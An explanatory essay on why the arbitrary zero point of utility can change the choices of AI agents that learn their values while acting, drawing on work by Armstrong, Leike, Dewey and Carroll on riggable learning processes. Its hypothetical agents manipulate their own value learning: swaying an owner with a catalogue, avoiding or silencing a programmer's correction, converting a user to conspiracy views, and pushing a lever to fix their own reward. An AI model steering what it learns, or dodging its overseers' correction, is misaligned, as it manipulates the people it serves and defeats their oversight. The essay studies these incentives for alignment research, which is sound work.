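# Why the zero point of utility matters when an agent can influence which values it learns

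## What does it mean to say that utility has no fixed zero?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that are better or more preferred. These numbers carry less information than quantities such as weights or prices, because adding 100 to all of them would not change any of the agent's choices. Decision theorists therefore treat the *zero point* of a utility function, the level from which it counts, as an arbitrary convention.

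Adding a constant to a utility function ordinarily doesn't change what an agent does, but there is an exception. If an agent is unsure which of several utility functions is the right one, and its actions can influence which one it settles on, then adding 100 to just one of them can change its behavior by giving it a reason to steer towards the function with the higher numbers. This problem arises mainly in research on artificial agents that learn their goals while they act. It comes from a single step in the argument for the ordinary rule, which is harmless in most settings and so is usually left unstated.

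### Expected utility and its scale

Agents seldom know for certain what an action will lead to. In expected utility theory, the rational choice is the action with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by the outcome's probability given the action, then adding the results. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. Carrying the umbrella is a nuisance and has a utility of 5 whether or not it rains. Getting wet has a utility of 0, and walking dry with free hands has a utility of 10. The walker should take the umbrella, because taking it has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4.

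Changing the three numbers to 4, 2 and 8 keeps the outcomes in the same order but changes which choice is better, since taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4. So a utility function has to convey more than a ranking. The relative sizes of the gaps also matter, because they reflect which gambles the walker would accept. With the first set of numbers, carrying the umbrella is halfway between the worst outcome and the best, so the walker would trade it for a coin toss between getting wet and staying dry without it. With the second set, it is only a third of the way up, so a one-in-three chance of staying dry without it would be enough. The forecast gives a 40% chance of staying dry, which is too low for the first walker but high enough for the second.

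Changes that keep the relative gaps intact are another matter. Add 100 to each of the first three numbers and the two totals become 105 and 104. Multiply them by 3 and the totals become 15 and 12. The walker takes the umbrella every time. In general, if $U(o)$ is the utility of outcome $o$, and $P_A(o)$ is its probability given action $A$, then multiplying by a positive number $k$ and adding a constant $c$ gives

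$$\sum_o P_A(o)\,[k\,U(o) + c] \;=\; k\sum_o P_A(o)\,U(o) \;+\; c .$$

The constant comes out of the sum whole because the probabilities add up to 1. Every action's expected utility rises by the same $c$, so $c$ disappears from any comparison between two actions, and the factor $k$ stretches the difference between them without changing its sign. (A negative $k$ would reverse every preference, which is why the rule excludes it.)

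Temperature behaves the same way. Celsius and Fahrenheit have different zeros and degrees of different sizes, and neither scale is wrong. Calling a 20 °C day twice as warm as a 10 °C day makes no sense, because the same two days are at 68 and 50 °F. Ratios of temperature differences, however, are the same in both scales. The step from 20 to 40 °C is twice the step from 10 to 20 °C, and in Fahrenheit those steps are 36 and 18 degrees. Measurement theorists call this an interval scale. The psychologist S. S. Stevens wrote in 1946 that the zero of such a scale is "a matter of convention or convenience", in a passage reproduced in Open Measure's *Interval Scale (Dictionary Entry)*. Nobody may add seven inches to every length, because an object of no length at all fixes the zero. The hardness scale for minerals is looser than either, since only the order of its numbers means anything.

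In an example from Arbital's *Utility function*, an agent values no ice cream at 0, vanilla at 5 and chocolate at 8. These numbers mean only that the agent prefers chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to nothing, and that the difference between vanilla and chocolate is 60% as large as the difference between nothing and vanilla. The rest is convention, because anyone building such a scale can start with any two outcomes that the agent does not rank equally and give them any two different numbers, as long as the better outcome gets the larger one. The agent's preferences between gambles then determine the number for every other outcome. Choosing the first two numbers amounts to choosing a zero point and a *unit*, the size of one step on the scale.

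This reasoning treats utility as a measure of preference, as most contemporary decision theorists do. Jeremy Bentham and the other classical utilitarians treated it as a measure of pleasure or happiness. Utility in their sense may have a natural zero, but an agent with a single utility function doesn't need it to make decisions.

### An agent that is unsure of its own values

People are often unsure what they ought to want. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. She knows all the relevant facts about what the money would do, but she does not know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she does not know what she ought to do.

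We can represent this condition by giving the agent several *value hypotheses* and a *credence* in each. A value hypothesis is a candidate for the utility function that the agent ought to maximise, and a credence is the probability the agent gives to that hypothesis. The credences add up to 1. To score an action, the agent multiplies how good the action is on each hypothesis by its credence in that hypothesis, then adds the results. It picks the action with the highest score.

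*Learning what to value* (Dewey, 2011) gives an early statement of this design for artificial agents. According to LessWrong's *Value Learning*, Dewey began by objecting that plain reinforcement learning trains a system to maximise the reward signal it receives, which can differ from what its designers value. Dewey proposed giving the agent a pool of possible utility functions instead of one, with a probability distribution over the pool that depends on everything the agent has done and observed. The agent looks ahead through the futures open to it and weights each utility function by the probability it would have in each future.

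It matters whether the agent weights utilities by the credences it has now or by the ones it will have later. The essay *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that has to deliver a sandwich to a customer who is either at home or at work. The drone thinks the two equally likely and can check which is right. Suppose a delivery to the right place is worth 1, a delivery to the wrong place is worth 0, and checking reduces the total by 0.1. If the drone judges every plan by its present credences, a delivery to either address is worth 0.5 and checking first lowers that to 0.4, so it will never check. If it judges each plan by the credences it will have after carrying it out, checking first is worth 0.9, because it will have gone to the address it knows to be right. A sensible value learner therefore has to score its plans by its later credences. This gives it a reason to learn,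 as it should, but also makes its future beliefs about value part of the calculation.

### Constants cancel, units do not

This example leaves out learning, so the agent's credences stay the same whatever it does. A gardening robot has room for one bed and is unsure whether its owner mainly wants vegetables or mainly wants flowers. It has a credence of 1/2 in each hypothesis. The first two columns of figures below give the utility of each planting under each hypothesis. The other three give the credence-weighted sum with the original utilities, with 100 added to the utilities under the flower hypothesis, and with the utilities under that hypothesis doubled instead.

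| Action | Vegetable hypothesis | Flower hypothesis | Weighted sum | Sum with 100 added to flower hypothesis | Sum with flower hypothesis doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant vegetables | 6 | 1 | 3.5 | 53.5 | 4 |
| Plant flowers | 2 | 4 | 3 | 53 | 5 |

Vegetables initially lead by half a point. Adding 100 to the flower hypothesis raises both sums by 50, so vegetables still lead by half a point. Doubling it instead puts flowers ahead by a full point. Neither change affects the choice of an owner who cares only about the flower hypothesis, since both are among the harmless changes described earlier. When the function is summed with another one, adding a constant still can't change which option wins, but rescaling can.

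The differences between the rows explain why. On the vegetable hypothesis, planting vegetables is better by 4, which counts for 2 after weighting. On the flower hypothesis it is worse by 3, which counts for 1.5. A constant has no effect on either difference. Multiplying the flower hypothesis by $k$ turns the 1.5 into $1.5k$, and the robot switches to flowers as soon as $k$ is more than 4/3. In symbols, with credence $p_i$ in hypothesis $i$, and with $U_i(a)$ now standing for the expected utility of action $a$ on that hypothesis,

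$$\sum_i p_i\,[U_i(a) + c_i] \;=\; \sum_i p_i\,U_i(a) \;+\; \sum_i p_i\,c_i ,$$

and the last term is the same for every action. Each hypothesis can have a constant of its own, as large as anyone likes. A multiplier is safe only if all the hypotheses share it.

Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty call two moral theories *unit-comparable* if the difference in value between two options on one theory can be expressed as a multiple of the difference between two options on the other. Two theories are *level-comparable* if an option's value on one can be said to be higher than an option's value on the other. MacAskill and colleagues defend maximising the credence-weighted sum, and for theories measured on an interval scale they require only unit-comparability.

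The same structure appears in welfare economics, with people in place of hypotheses. *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson, 1999) uses the term "cardinal unit comparability" when each person's utility function can be shifted by its own constant but all must be scaled by the same multiplier. This is all the comparability utilitarianism needs to rank states of society by total utility, as long as the population is fixed.

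The unit of utility is still hard to choose. If utility only measures preference, nothing in Alice's or Bob's preferences shows that 10 on Alice's scale is worth 10 on Bob's, and the same difficulty arises between rival moral theories. An agent with several value hypotheses cannot avoid the problem, because adding up their utilities already assumes some choice of units. By contrast, the agent does not seem to need to choose a zero point.

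The economists' proviso about a fixed population matters because a constant added to everyone's utility does not cancel when populations differ in size. Suppose one society has two people with a utility of 5 each, and another has three people with 4 each. The totals are 10 and 12, so the larger society is better. If we subtract 3 from everyone's utility, the totals become 4 and 3, and the smaller society is better, because we subtracted 3 twice from one total and three times from the other. Utilitarians who want to compare populations of different sizes therefore have to say where zero lies. Blackorby and colleagues discuss theories that do so by setting a critical level of lifetime utility above which an extra life counts as an improvement. More generally, adding a constant to the utilities in a weighted sum can change the comparison unless the weights are the same on both sides.

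### What the calculation took for granted

The gardening robot made only one choice. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that learns as it acts. The agent takes an action, receives an observation, and repeats this for a fixed number of turns. The record of its actions and observations is a *history*, which is complete after the last turn. A *policy* is a rule that determines the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its possible next actions, after each possible history so far. The environment determines the probabilities of the observations. A *learning process* is the rule that turns a complete history into credences over the value hypotheses. In this setting, the hypotheses are reward functions, each of which assigns a number to every complete history.

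The value of a policy $\pi$ is then

$$V(\pi) \;=\; \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\sum_i p_i(h)\,R_i(h),$$

where $h$ runs over the complete histories, $P(h \mid \pi)$ is the probability of a history if the agent follows the policy, $R_i$ is the $i$-th reward function, and $p_i(h)$ is the credence in it at the end of that history. Apart from the notation, this is the robot's credence-weighted sum, averaged over everything that might happen. Only one thing is new. The credence was a plain number $p_i$ in the garden, and here it is $p_i(h)$, which depends on the history and so, in part, on what the agent did.

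Armstrong and colleagues point out that the inner sum can be written as a single reward function over histories, so the agent is an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. Adding a constant to this combined function does not change the agent's choices, as the theory requires. But adding a constant to one of the component reward functions is equivalent to adding a constant to the whole only if that component has the same weight in every history.

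The matching assumption is easy to overlook in the standard theory of choice because it seems so natural there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the states of the world in a decision problem as things outside the decision-maker's control. Rain is an example, since carrying an umbrella does not cause it. The garden table treated the owner's wishes the same way. Both hypotheses had probability 1/2 in both rows, so planting flowers did not make the flower hypothesis more credible.

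According to *Value learners & wireheading*, Dewey thought that a value learner would be in much the same position, unable to deliberately raise the probability of one of its utility functions, provided that the distribution over them was well behaved. This condition can fail because human values are somewhat changeable, and an AI system that learns from people could also affect what they value. Gathering evidence does no harm by itself, because a drone that checks an address cannot choose which address it will find. But if the robot could get its owner to ask for flowers, the two rows of the table would no longer have the same credences, and the added 100 would no longer cancel.

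## How does a constant come to affect the choice?

Suppose the gardening robot can show its owner a catalogue of flowers before it plants anything, and that seeing the catalogue would lead the owner to talk about flowers enough to raise the robot's credence in the flower hypothesis from 0.5 to 0.6. With the original utilities, the robot does better by not showing the catalogue. If it doesn't show it, its best plan is to plant vegetables, which scores 3.5. If it does, vegetables score 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 1 = 3 and flowers score 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.2, so its best plan scores only 3.2.

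Adding 100 to the utilities under the flower hypothesis raises the expected utility of the best plan without the catalogue by 50, to 53.5, and that of the best plan with it by 60, to 63.2, so the robot now fetches the catalogue. The addition changes neither the garden nor how an owner who wants flowers ranks the two plantings. The catalogue plan comes out ahead only because the catalogue moves another tenth of the robot's credence onto the hypothesis with the larger numbers. With a constant $c$ in place of 100, the robot compares $3.5 + 0.5c$ with $3.2 + 0.6c$, and it fetches the catalogue whenever $c$ is more than 3.

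### The term that does not cancel

The general case takes only a few lines. Take the value $V(\pi)$ of a policy $\pi$, which averages the credence-weighted rewards over all complete histories, and add a constant $c_i$ to each reward function $R_i$. Since $c_i$ is the same in every history, it can move outside the sum over histories:

$$V_c(\pi) \;=\; \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,\sum_i p_i(h)\,[R_i(h) + c_i] \;=\; V(\pi) \;+\; \sum_i c_i\,q_i(\pi),$$

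$$\text{where}\quad q_i(\pi) \;=\; \sum_h P(h \mid \pi)\,p_i(h).$$

$q_i(\pi)$ is the *expected final credence* in hypothesis $i$, meaning the average credence the hypothesis will have at the end if the agent follows $\pi$. In the garden without the catalogue, this was 1/2 for every action, so the constant contributed the same amount to each. Here it can depend on $\pi$, so the constant may contribute different amounts to different policies.

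*Learning and manipulating learning*, an essay that introduces the paper by Armstrong and colleagues, shows the difference between learning and influence with a coin that has landed out of an AI's sight. One reward function is correct if the coin shows heads, and another if it shows tails. If the AI looks, its final credence in the heads function will be 1 or 0 with equal probability, which averages 1/2. If it doesn't look, its final credence will stay at 1/2. Adding a constant $c$ to the heads function therefore adds $c/2$ to the value of both looking and not looking, and gives the AI no reason to prefer either. But if the AI can also pick up the coin and set it down heads up, that policy has an expected final credence of 1, so the constant adds the whole of $c$ to its value.

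To see what this does to a choice, take the difference between two policies:

$$V_c(\pi) - V_c(\pi') \;=\; \big[V(\pi) - V(\pi')\big] \;+\; \sum_i c_i\,\big[q_i(\pi) - q_i(\pi')\big].$$

The first bracket is the comparison before the constants were added, and the second term is their effect. The second term vanishes if the two policies have the same expected final credences, whatever the constants are. It also vanishes if all the constants are equal, because the credences add up to 1 under both policies, so the differences in credence between the policies add up to 0. The old rule therefore still holds in a weaker form. Adding 100 to the utility under every hypothesis doesn't affect the choice, because only the differences between the constants matter. The number of independent differences is one less than the number of hypotheses, so an agent with ten hypotheses has nine.

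With two hypotheses the point at which the choice flips has a simple form. Suppose $\pi$ leads by an amount $D$ before the constants come in, and $\pi'$ has the higher expected final credence in the first hypothesis, by an amount $d$. Then the agent switches to $\pi'$ when

$$c_1 - c_2 \;>\; \frac{D}{d}.$$

For the catalogue, $D$ is 0.3 and $d$ is 0.1, which gives the 3 found above. With more hypotheses, the extra term is at most the total credence that moves multiplied by the gap between the largest and smallest constants.

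For a given lead, halving the influence doubles the constant needed to overturn it. Weak influence is therefore less of a concern if the constants are modest, but ordinary utility theory puts no limit on them. As long as $d$ isn't exactly zero, some constant is large enough to reverse the choice. As the constant grows further, the agent's choice comes to depend almost entirely on its expected final credence in the favoured hypothesis, and the rewards only break ties.

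### The child and the two parents

Armstrong and colleagues illustrate their framework with a child who chooses between two reward functions, one for becoming a banker and one for becoming a doctor, by asking a parent and accepting the answer. In the simplest version, the child takes a single action, asking either the mother or the father, and already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". Banking gives reward more easily, so in every history the banker function is worth 10 and the doctor function 1. Asking the mother therefore has a value of 10 and asking the father a value of 1, so the child asks the mother.

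Each function assigns the same number to every history, so neither favours asking one parent over the other. On its own, a utility function that is always 10 expresses no preferences, and the same is true of one that is always 1 or always 0. The nine-point advantage of asking the mother comes entirely from the zero points.

Armstrong and colleagues then add a penalty of 1 for asking the mother, under both reward functions. The table shows the resulting numbers and how they change if we subtract 9 from the banker function.

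| | Ask the mother, who says "banker" | Ask the father, who says "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Banker function | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor function | 0 | 1 |
| Value to the child | 9 | 1 |
| Banker function minus 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Value to the child after the subtraction | 0 | 1 |

Asking the father scores one point higher under both reward functions. The child asks the mother anyway, which it values at 9 against 1 for asking the father, because it compares the banker function's score for one action with the doctor function's score for the other. It gives up a point under either function in order to learn the one with the higher scores. After the subtraction, the two reward functions are identical, so the child asks the father.

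The lead was 8, and asking the mother moves the child's credence in the banker function from 0 to 1, so subtracting anything more than 8 from that function would have worked. But subtracting too much can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the penalty falls on asking the father instead. Asking the mother now scores one point higher under both functions, and the child will ask her as long as we have subtracted less than 10. If we subtract 20, it wrongly asks the father. Only a subtraction between 8 and 10 gives the right answer in both versions. With a penalty of 0.1 instead of 1, the range shrinks to between 8.9 and 9.1. The less the choice of parent changes the reward under each function, the more precisely someone has to set the zero points.

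The child's original choice may be reasonable if there is a common standard for comparing a 10 on the banker function with a 1 on the doctor function. One could argue that the numbers record how well the child can expect to do in each career, and that it is better to succeed at banking than to struggle in medicine. But the banker function ranks a banker's possible lives and the doctor function ranks a doctor's, so the two functions don't supply a common standard by themselves. The calculation compares their values anyway, which assumes level-comparability, something an agent with fixed credences never needed.

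An agent can make the same sort of sacrifice after it has finished its useful work. *Reward function learning*, an earlier essay by Armstrong, describes a household robot that is unsure whether its job is cooking or washing, and whose credences depend on the position of a lever that it can push itself. There are two pizzas to cook, worth 1 in total under the cooking function, and every turn reduces the reward by 0.05 under both functions. If the robot cooks the pizzas and switches itself off, it scores 0.95 under the cooking function and −0.05 under the washing function, which gives an expected score of 0.45 at credences of one half. If it cooks the pizzas and then walks to the lever and sets it to "cook", it loses another 0.15 on the walk, but it now counts only the cooking function and scores 0.8. So it takes the walk, just to make the finished pizzas count in full. If we subtract a constant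 greater than 0.7 from the cooking function, the robot does better by switching off as soon as the pizzas are cooked.

### Cake or death

Armstrong had described the problem years earlier in *Cake, or death!*, an essay named after an Eddie Izzard sketch. An agent assigns probability one half to each of two utility functions. The first awards one point for each cake the agent gives someone, and the second awards one point for each death. The agent can produce either one cake or three deaths. It can first ask its programmer whether cake or death is better. Asking carries no penalty, and the answer removes all its uncertainty.

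If the agent has no idea what the programmer will say, it behaves sensibly and asks. Asking leads to one cake half the time, which the agent will then value at 1, and to three deaths the other half, which it will then value at 3, for an average of 2. If it doesn't ask, its best option is to produce three deaths, worth 3 on one hypothesis and 0 on the other, or 1.5 on average.

The problem arises when the agent works out that the programmer would answer "cake". Asking is then worth 1, while not asking is still worth 1.5, because in this design the agent's credences change only when it hears an answer, and predicting the answer leaves them at one half. The agent therefore doesn't ask, and it produces three deaths even though it knows what the programmer would have said. It would also accept a loss of up to half a point to stop the programmer from speaking.

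Adding a constant $c$ to the cake function changes both totals. If the agent asks, it becomes certain of that function and collects all of $c$, for a total of $1 + c$. If it doesn't ask, it collects half of $c$, for a total of $1.5 + 0.5c$. The agent therefore asks when $c$ is greater than 1. Subtracting more than 1 from the death function has the same effect, because only the difference between the two constants matters. In either case, asking is the right choice, but the agent makes it for a poor reason, because it would value hearing "cake" just as much if it could bribe the programmer to say it.

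To cover the cases between complete ignorance and complete certainty, suppose the agent expects the answer "cake" with probability $r$, while its credences still stay at one half if it doesn't ask. Asking is then worth $r + 3(1 - r)$, and the expected final credence in the cake function is $r$.

| Probability of the answer "cake" | Value of asking | Value of not asking | The agent asks if the constant on the cake function is |
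|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.5 | anything at all |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 1.5 | above −3 |
| 0.75 | 1.5 | 1.5 | above 0 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | above 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | above 1 |

In the first row, the expected final credence is the same whether or not the agent asks, so the zero point doesn't matter. In the second row, the agent asks with its original numbers and looks well designed, but subtracting 4 from the cake function would stop it from asking. An agent can therefore behave well only because of where its zero points happen to be.

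The essay attributes the problem to how the agent forms its credences. It proposes "conservation of expected correctness", under which neither acting nor failing to act should change the credence the agent expects to have in a utility function. One reader objected that an agent that knows the programmer will say "cake" already has enough evidence to conclude that cake is right. The reply was that the essay's possible worlds contain only what actually happens, so an agent that never asks is in a world without an answer. The reader then pointed out that the problem seems to disappear if a possible world also includes what would happen under each of the agent's other strategies. I think both sides are right and disagree only about what the credences should depend on.

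The older design, which the essay calls naive, is not affected by zero points, but it cannot learn. It scores the future by the agent's current credences, like the sandwich drone that never checked the address. Suppose again that the agent has no idea what the programmer will say. If it asks, there is an even chance that it will make one cake, worth 0.5 by its current credences, and an even chance that it will produce three deaths, worth 1.5. Asking is therefore worth 1, and not asking is worth 1.5. Adding $c$ to the cake function raises both totals by $c/2$, because the credences in the calculation are one half whatever the agent does. The constant therefore doesn't change the choice, and the agent still does not ask.

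The agent refuses to ask because its present mixture of the two functions ranks three deaths highest, and it can take that action without asking. If the programmer says "death", the answer changes nothing. If the programmer says "cake", the agent will do something the mixture ranks lower. So by the agent's present standard, an answer can never improve the outcome and may worsen it. Changing the units doesn't fix this either. If the best cake option and the best death option are worth $a$ and $b$ on their own functions, asking scores $(a + b)/4$ and not asking scores half of whichever value is larger, which is never less.

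Scoring plans by the agent's later credences removes its reluctance to ask, but it also allows the constants to affect its choice. Constants can have this effect only through credences that depend partly on the agent's actions, as its later credences do.

### One utility function instead of several

This is consistent with the ordinary rule about constants, which applies to the single compound function $\sum_i p_i(h)\,R_i(h)$ that the agent maximises. Adding $c_i$ to each component adds $\sum_i c_i\,p_i(h)$ to the whole. When the learning process always ends in certainty, as it does for the child, $p_i(h)$ is 1 in histories where the agent learned hypothesis $i$ and 0 otherwise. The addition is then a bonus of $c_i$ for every history in which the agent learned hypothesis $i$. A bonus that depends on the history is a new preference rather than a constant, and an agent that acts on it is behaving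 consistently with expected utility theory.

On this reading, the child wants to hear the word "banker" and would give up as many as nine points for it, but gives up only one. It isn't confused about its values. The problem comes from how the two reward functions were written. A designer who writes each function separately, thinking only about what a good banker or a good doctor would do, has no reason to care whether the function's values run from 0 to 1 or from 9 to 10. Once the functions go into the sum, that arbitrary choice gives the agent a definite preference about what to learn.

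Welfare economists met a version of this problem long before. Broome (1993), in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference*, considers someone whose taste for comfort over excitement grows with age. At age $t$, with comfort $c$ and excitement $e$, one utility function for this person is

$$U \;=\; \frac{t}{100}\log c \;+\; \Big(1 - \frac{t}{100}\Big)\log e.$$

Multiplying the function by $100/t$ gives a second function that represents the same preferences at every age. Suppose the logarithms are base 10 and the person has 100 units of comfort and 10 of excitement. Between the ages of 20 and 50, the first function rises from 1.2 to 1.5 and the second falls from 6 to 3. Neither change shows whether the person likes getting older, because age causes the preferences here and neither function represents preferences over age itself.

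Broome's general rule allows any increasing transformation of the utilities, and the transformation may differ from one value of the cause to the next. Adding a separate constant for each value is the simplest case. What the agent learns is likewise a cause of its later preferences, and the compound function treats it as something the agent has preferences about. In Broome's career example, an academic may prefer an academic's life, and a financial adviser the adviser's life, without either being irrational or badly informed. These points show that the numbers 10 and 1 are no evidence for a preference between learning "banker" and learning "doctor", but they don't show that such a preference would be a mistake.

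The same arithmetic applies when a person's values change, rather than an agent's credences about them. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI system that can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories. By Bob's original reward function, each exposure is worth −100, but exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and by his new reward function each exposure is worth 100. A system that scores each step by the reward function Bob has at the time will always choose exposure if it runs for more than two steps, because it loses 100 at the first step and gains 100 at each later one.

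A constant counts once for every step that Bob spends with the reward function it is added to. If we subtract 100 per step from the conspiracy theorist's function, the later steps yield no reward and the system never recovers its first loss. Bob the conspiracy theorist would still want the material just as much. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the conflict between Bob's two reward functions depends on the numbers they chose. A constant can remove the system's incentive to convert Bob, but it can't remove that conflict, because each function would still rank the system's policies in the same order.

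Forbidding all compound functions would rule out some good goals. In *Reward functions and updating assumptions can hide a multitude of sins*, Armstrong gives the example of an AI that knows an operation would help a patient but may operate only with the patient's consent. Its reward depends on the operation if the patient agrees and on something else if the patient refuses, so it has a reason to seek agreement. Hunger has a similar structure, because people want food when they are hungry and not when they are full. In the consent case, the designer may intend the difference in reward level between agreeing and refusing, since a patient who agrees ends up healthier. Armstrong acknowledges the unsolved problem of specifying which ways of persuading the patient are acceptable and what counts as real consent.

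The essay grew out of an exchange with the AI alignment researcher Rohin Shah about cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a human knows the reward function and an AI system has to infer it while helping to maximise it. Shah argued that such a system cannot gain by steering its own learning, because the true reward function is fixed from the start and the system's beliefs about it obey the laws of probability. Armstrong answered that a compound function could be one of the candidate reward functions, and a system that believed it was the true one would behave exactly as though it were steering its learning. Shah accepted this but considered it a fault in the system's initial beliefs or its rule for updating them, not manipulation of the learning.

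They agreed that steering is impossible when the beliefs concern something the system truly cannot influence. Armstrong still worried that a design can seem to meet this condition when it doesn't. For example, "Start at 50–50 between cake and death, and update on what the programmer says" sounds like ordinary learning from evidence, but it lets the agent decide whether the programmer says anything, and perhaps what the programmer says.

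## Which learning processes make the zero point matter?

A child who asks one parent which career is best, and believes the answer, may be learning something about the world or may be choosing its own career by choosing which parent to ask. The child follows the same rule in both cases, so which one it is doing depends on what it expects each parent to say. Armstrong and colleagues distinguish such cases using two properties of a learning process, *uninfluenceable* and *unriggable*. If the process is uninfluenceable, adding constants to the reward functions cannot affect the agent's choice. Unriggability very nearly guarantees the same thing, but the guarantee can fail when there are three or more reward functions.

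### Conservation of expected evidence

Both properties build on a fact about ordinary beliefs. Suppose an agent has credence $P(x)$ in a claim $x$ and is about to make an observation that will come out as either $o$ or not-$o$. Averaging the two credences it might end up with gives

$$P(x \mid o)\,P(o) \;+\; P(x \mid \text{not-}o)\,P(\text{not-}o) \;=\; P(x).$$

By conservation of expected evidence, the agent can expect its credence to change, but it can't expect the change to go in a particular direction. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) compares this to Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which holds roughly that someone who knows what their probabilities will be later should have those probabilities now. It calls the matching condition on values "conservation of expected ethics", which *Cake, or death!* had called "conservation of expected correctness".

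Bayes' rule guarantees conservation for beliefs about facts, but a designer has to build it in for values. The AI in the coin example can set the coin heads up and then adopt the reward function that goes with heads. Once it has settled on that plan, its credence in heads is 1 and stays at 1, so its beliefs don't drift predictably. But another plan would have given a credence of 1/2. *Reward function learning* therefore requires that the credences obey the conservation law under each policy and that they not depend on which policy the agent follows.

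The formal definitions need one more term. An *environment* $\mu$ gives the probability of each observation after any history and action. The agent doesn't know which environment it is in, and it starts with a prior probability for each. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the environment alone determines how likely each reward function is to be the right one, and the agent's final credence is its best estimate of that:

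$$p_i(h) \;=\; \sum_\mu P(\mu \mid h)\,\eta_i(\mu).$$

Here $\eta_i(\mu)$ is the probability that $R_i$ is right in environment $\mu$, and $P(\mu \mid h)$ is the agent's probability for that environment after the complete history $h$. The agent's actions affect how much it finds out about $\mu$, but not which $\mu$ it is in.

Unriggability is a condition on averages. At the end of a history the agent's credences define an average reward function, $\bar R_h = \sum_i p_i(h)\,R_i$. The process is unriggable if, after every partial history $h_m$, the expected value of this average,

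$$\sum_h P(h \mid h_m, \pi)\,\bar R_h,$$

is the same for every policy $\pi$. Otherwise it is riggable. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because averaging $P(\mu \mid h)$ over the histories that a policy might produce gives back the agent's present $P(\mu)$, and the policy drops out.

An unriggable learning process would remove the household robot's incentive to walk to the lever to make its finished pizzas count in full. Nothing the robot does next can change the average reward function it expects to end with, so the walk can't raise the expected value of pizzas it has already cooked.

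### One rule under three priors

The career example has four possible environments: BB, BD, DB and DD. The first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's, with B for "banker" and D for "doctor". Armstrong and colleagues keep the child's rule fixed and change only the prior.

| What the child believes | Expected final credence in "banker" if it asks the mother | The same if it asks the father | Learning process |
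|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree (BB or DD, 1/2 each) | 1/2 | 1/2 | Uninfluenceable |
| Their answers are independent (all four, 1/4 each) | 1/2 | 1/2 | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" (BD) | 1 | 0 | Riggable |

If the parents agree, there is a fact about which career is right, and either parent will reveal it. If they disagree and the child already knows what each will say, it learns nothing by asking and simply chooses.

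The middle row has the same numbers as the first, so it takes an argument to show that its process is influenceable. Suppose it were uninfluenceable, so that each environment had its own probability that banking is right. When the mother says "banker", the child knows it is in BB or BD, with equal probability, and becomes certain that banking is right. Banking must then be certainly right in both environments. When the father says "doctor", the child knows it is in BD or DD, and becomes certain that medicine is right, so banking must be certainly wrong in both. Banking can't be both certainly right and certainly wrong in BD, so the process must be influenceable, and the right career in BD depends on which parent the child asks.

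Whether a learning rule is riggable thus depends on the agent's beliefs about the environment as well as on the rule. How sensible a rule sounds is also a poor guide to whether it is riggable. *Learning and manipulating learning* describes an AI that wants to know whether people prefer cake or death and meets two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. If the AI immediately asks a guard at random and believes the answer, it is learning about something real, though perhaps not what its designers wanted. If it first works out which guard is truthful and plans to believe only that one, the process is riggable. The AI may discover that the truthful guard is likely to say "cake" when deaths are easier to produce, in which case it does better to leave without asking.

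### The exact condition

The earlier derivation showed that constants drop out of the choice if every expected final credence $q_i(\pi)$ is the same under every policy.

Conversely, suppose $q_i(\pi)$ depends on the policy for at least one hypothesis. Adding a large enough constant to $R_i$ leads the agent to choose a policy that maximizes $q_i$, and subtracting a large enough constant leads it to choose one that minimizes $q_i$. No policy does both, so the constant changes the choice. Zero points therefore matter if and only if some expected final credence depends on the policy.

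We only need to check this from the start of the agent's life. If two continuations of some reachable partial history led to different expected credences, two complete policies that differed only from that point on would also have different expected credences.

For an uninfluenceable process, $q_i = \sum_\mu P(\mu)\,\eta_i(\mu)$, which doesn't depend on the policy, so the zero points never affect what the agent chooses. But the process only has to be uninfluenceable according to the agent's beliefs. A child who is convinced that its parents agree will ignore any constant added to the banker function, even if the parents actually disagree and its career depends on which parent is nearer. A reader of *Learning and manipulating learning* raised the related worry that if people's answers can be influenced, a prior that rules this out makes strange assumptions about the world and may make the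 agent's behaviour unsafe or inefficient.

### How an unriggable process can still depend on the zero point

With two different reward functions, an unriggable process always has fixed expected credences, because an average such as $0.5R_1 + 0.5R_2$ determines its weights. With three functions, the expected credences may not be fixed.

We can add a compromise hypothesis to the gardening robot example. It values each planting at the average of its values under the vegetable and flower hypotheses, which is 3.5 for vegetables and 3 for flowers. The robot can adopt the compromise directly, or it can ask its owner, who is equally likely to say "vegetables" or "flowers", and believe the answer.

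This process is unriggable by the definition, because adopting the compromise gives the robot the compromise function for certain, and asking gives it an equal chance of learning either of the other two functions, whose average is the compromise function. If the robot asks, it will plant what the owner wants and score 6 for vegetables or 4 for flowers, an average of 5. If it adopts the compromise, it will plant vegetables and score 3.5. The robot therefore asks. If we add 2 to the compromise function alone, adopting the compromise scores 5.5 and asking still scores 5, so the robot no longer asks. Adding any constant above 1.5 has this effect.

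The expected final credence in the compromise is 1 under one policy and 0 under the other, so the exact condition gives the right answer where "unriggable" does not. Adding the constant also makes the process riggable, because the compromise function is then worth 2 more than the average of the other two, and the two policies lead to different average functions. Whether a process with three or more hypotheses is unriggable can therefore depend on where the zeros are.

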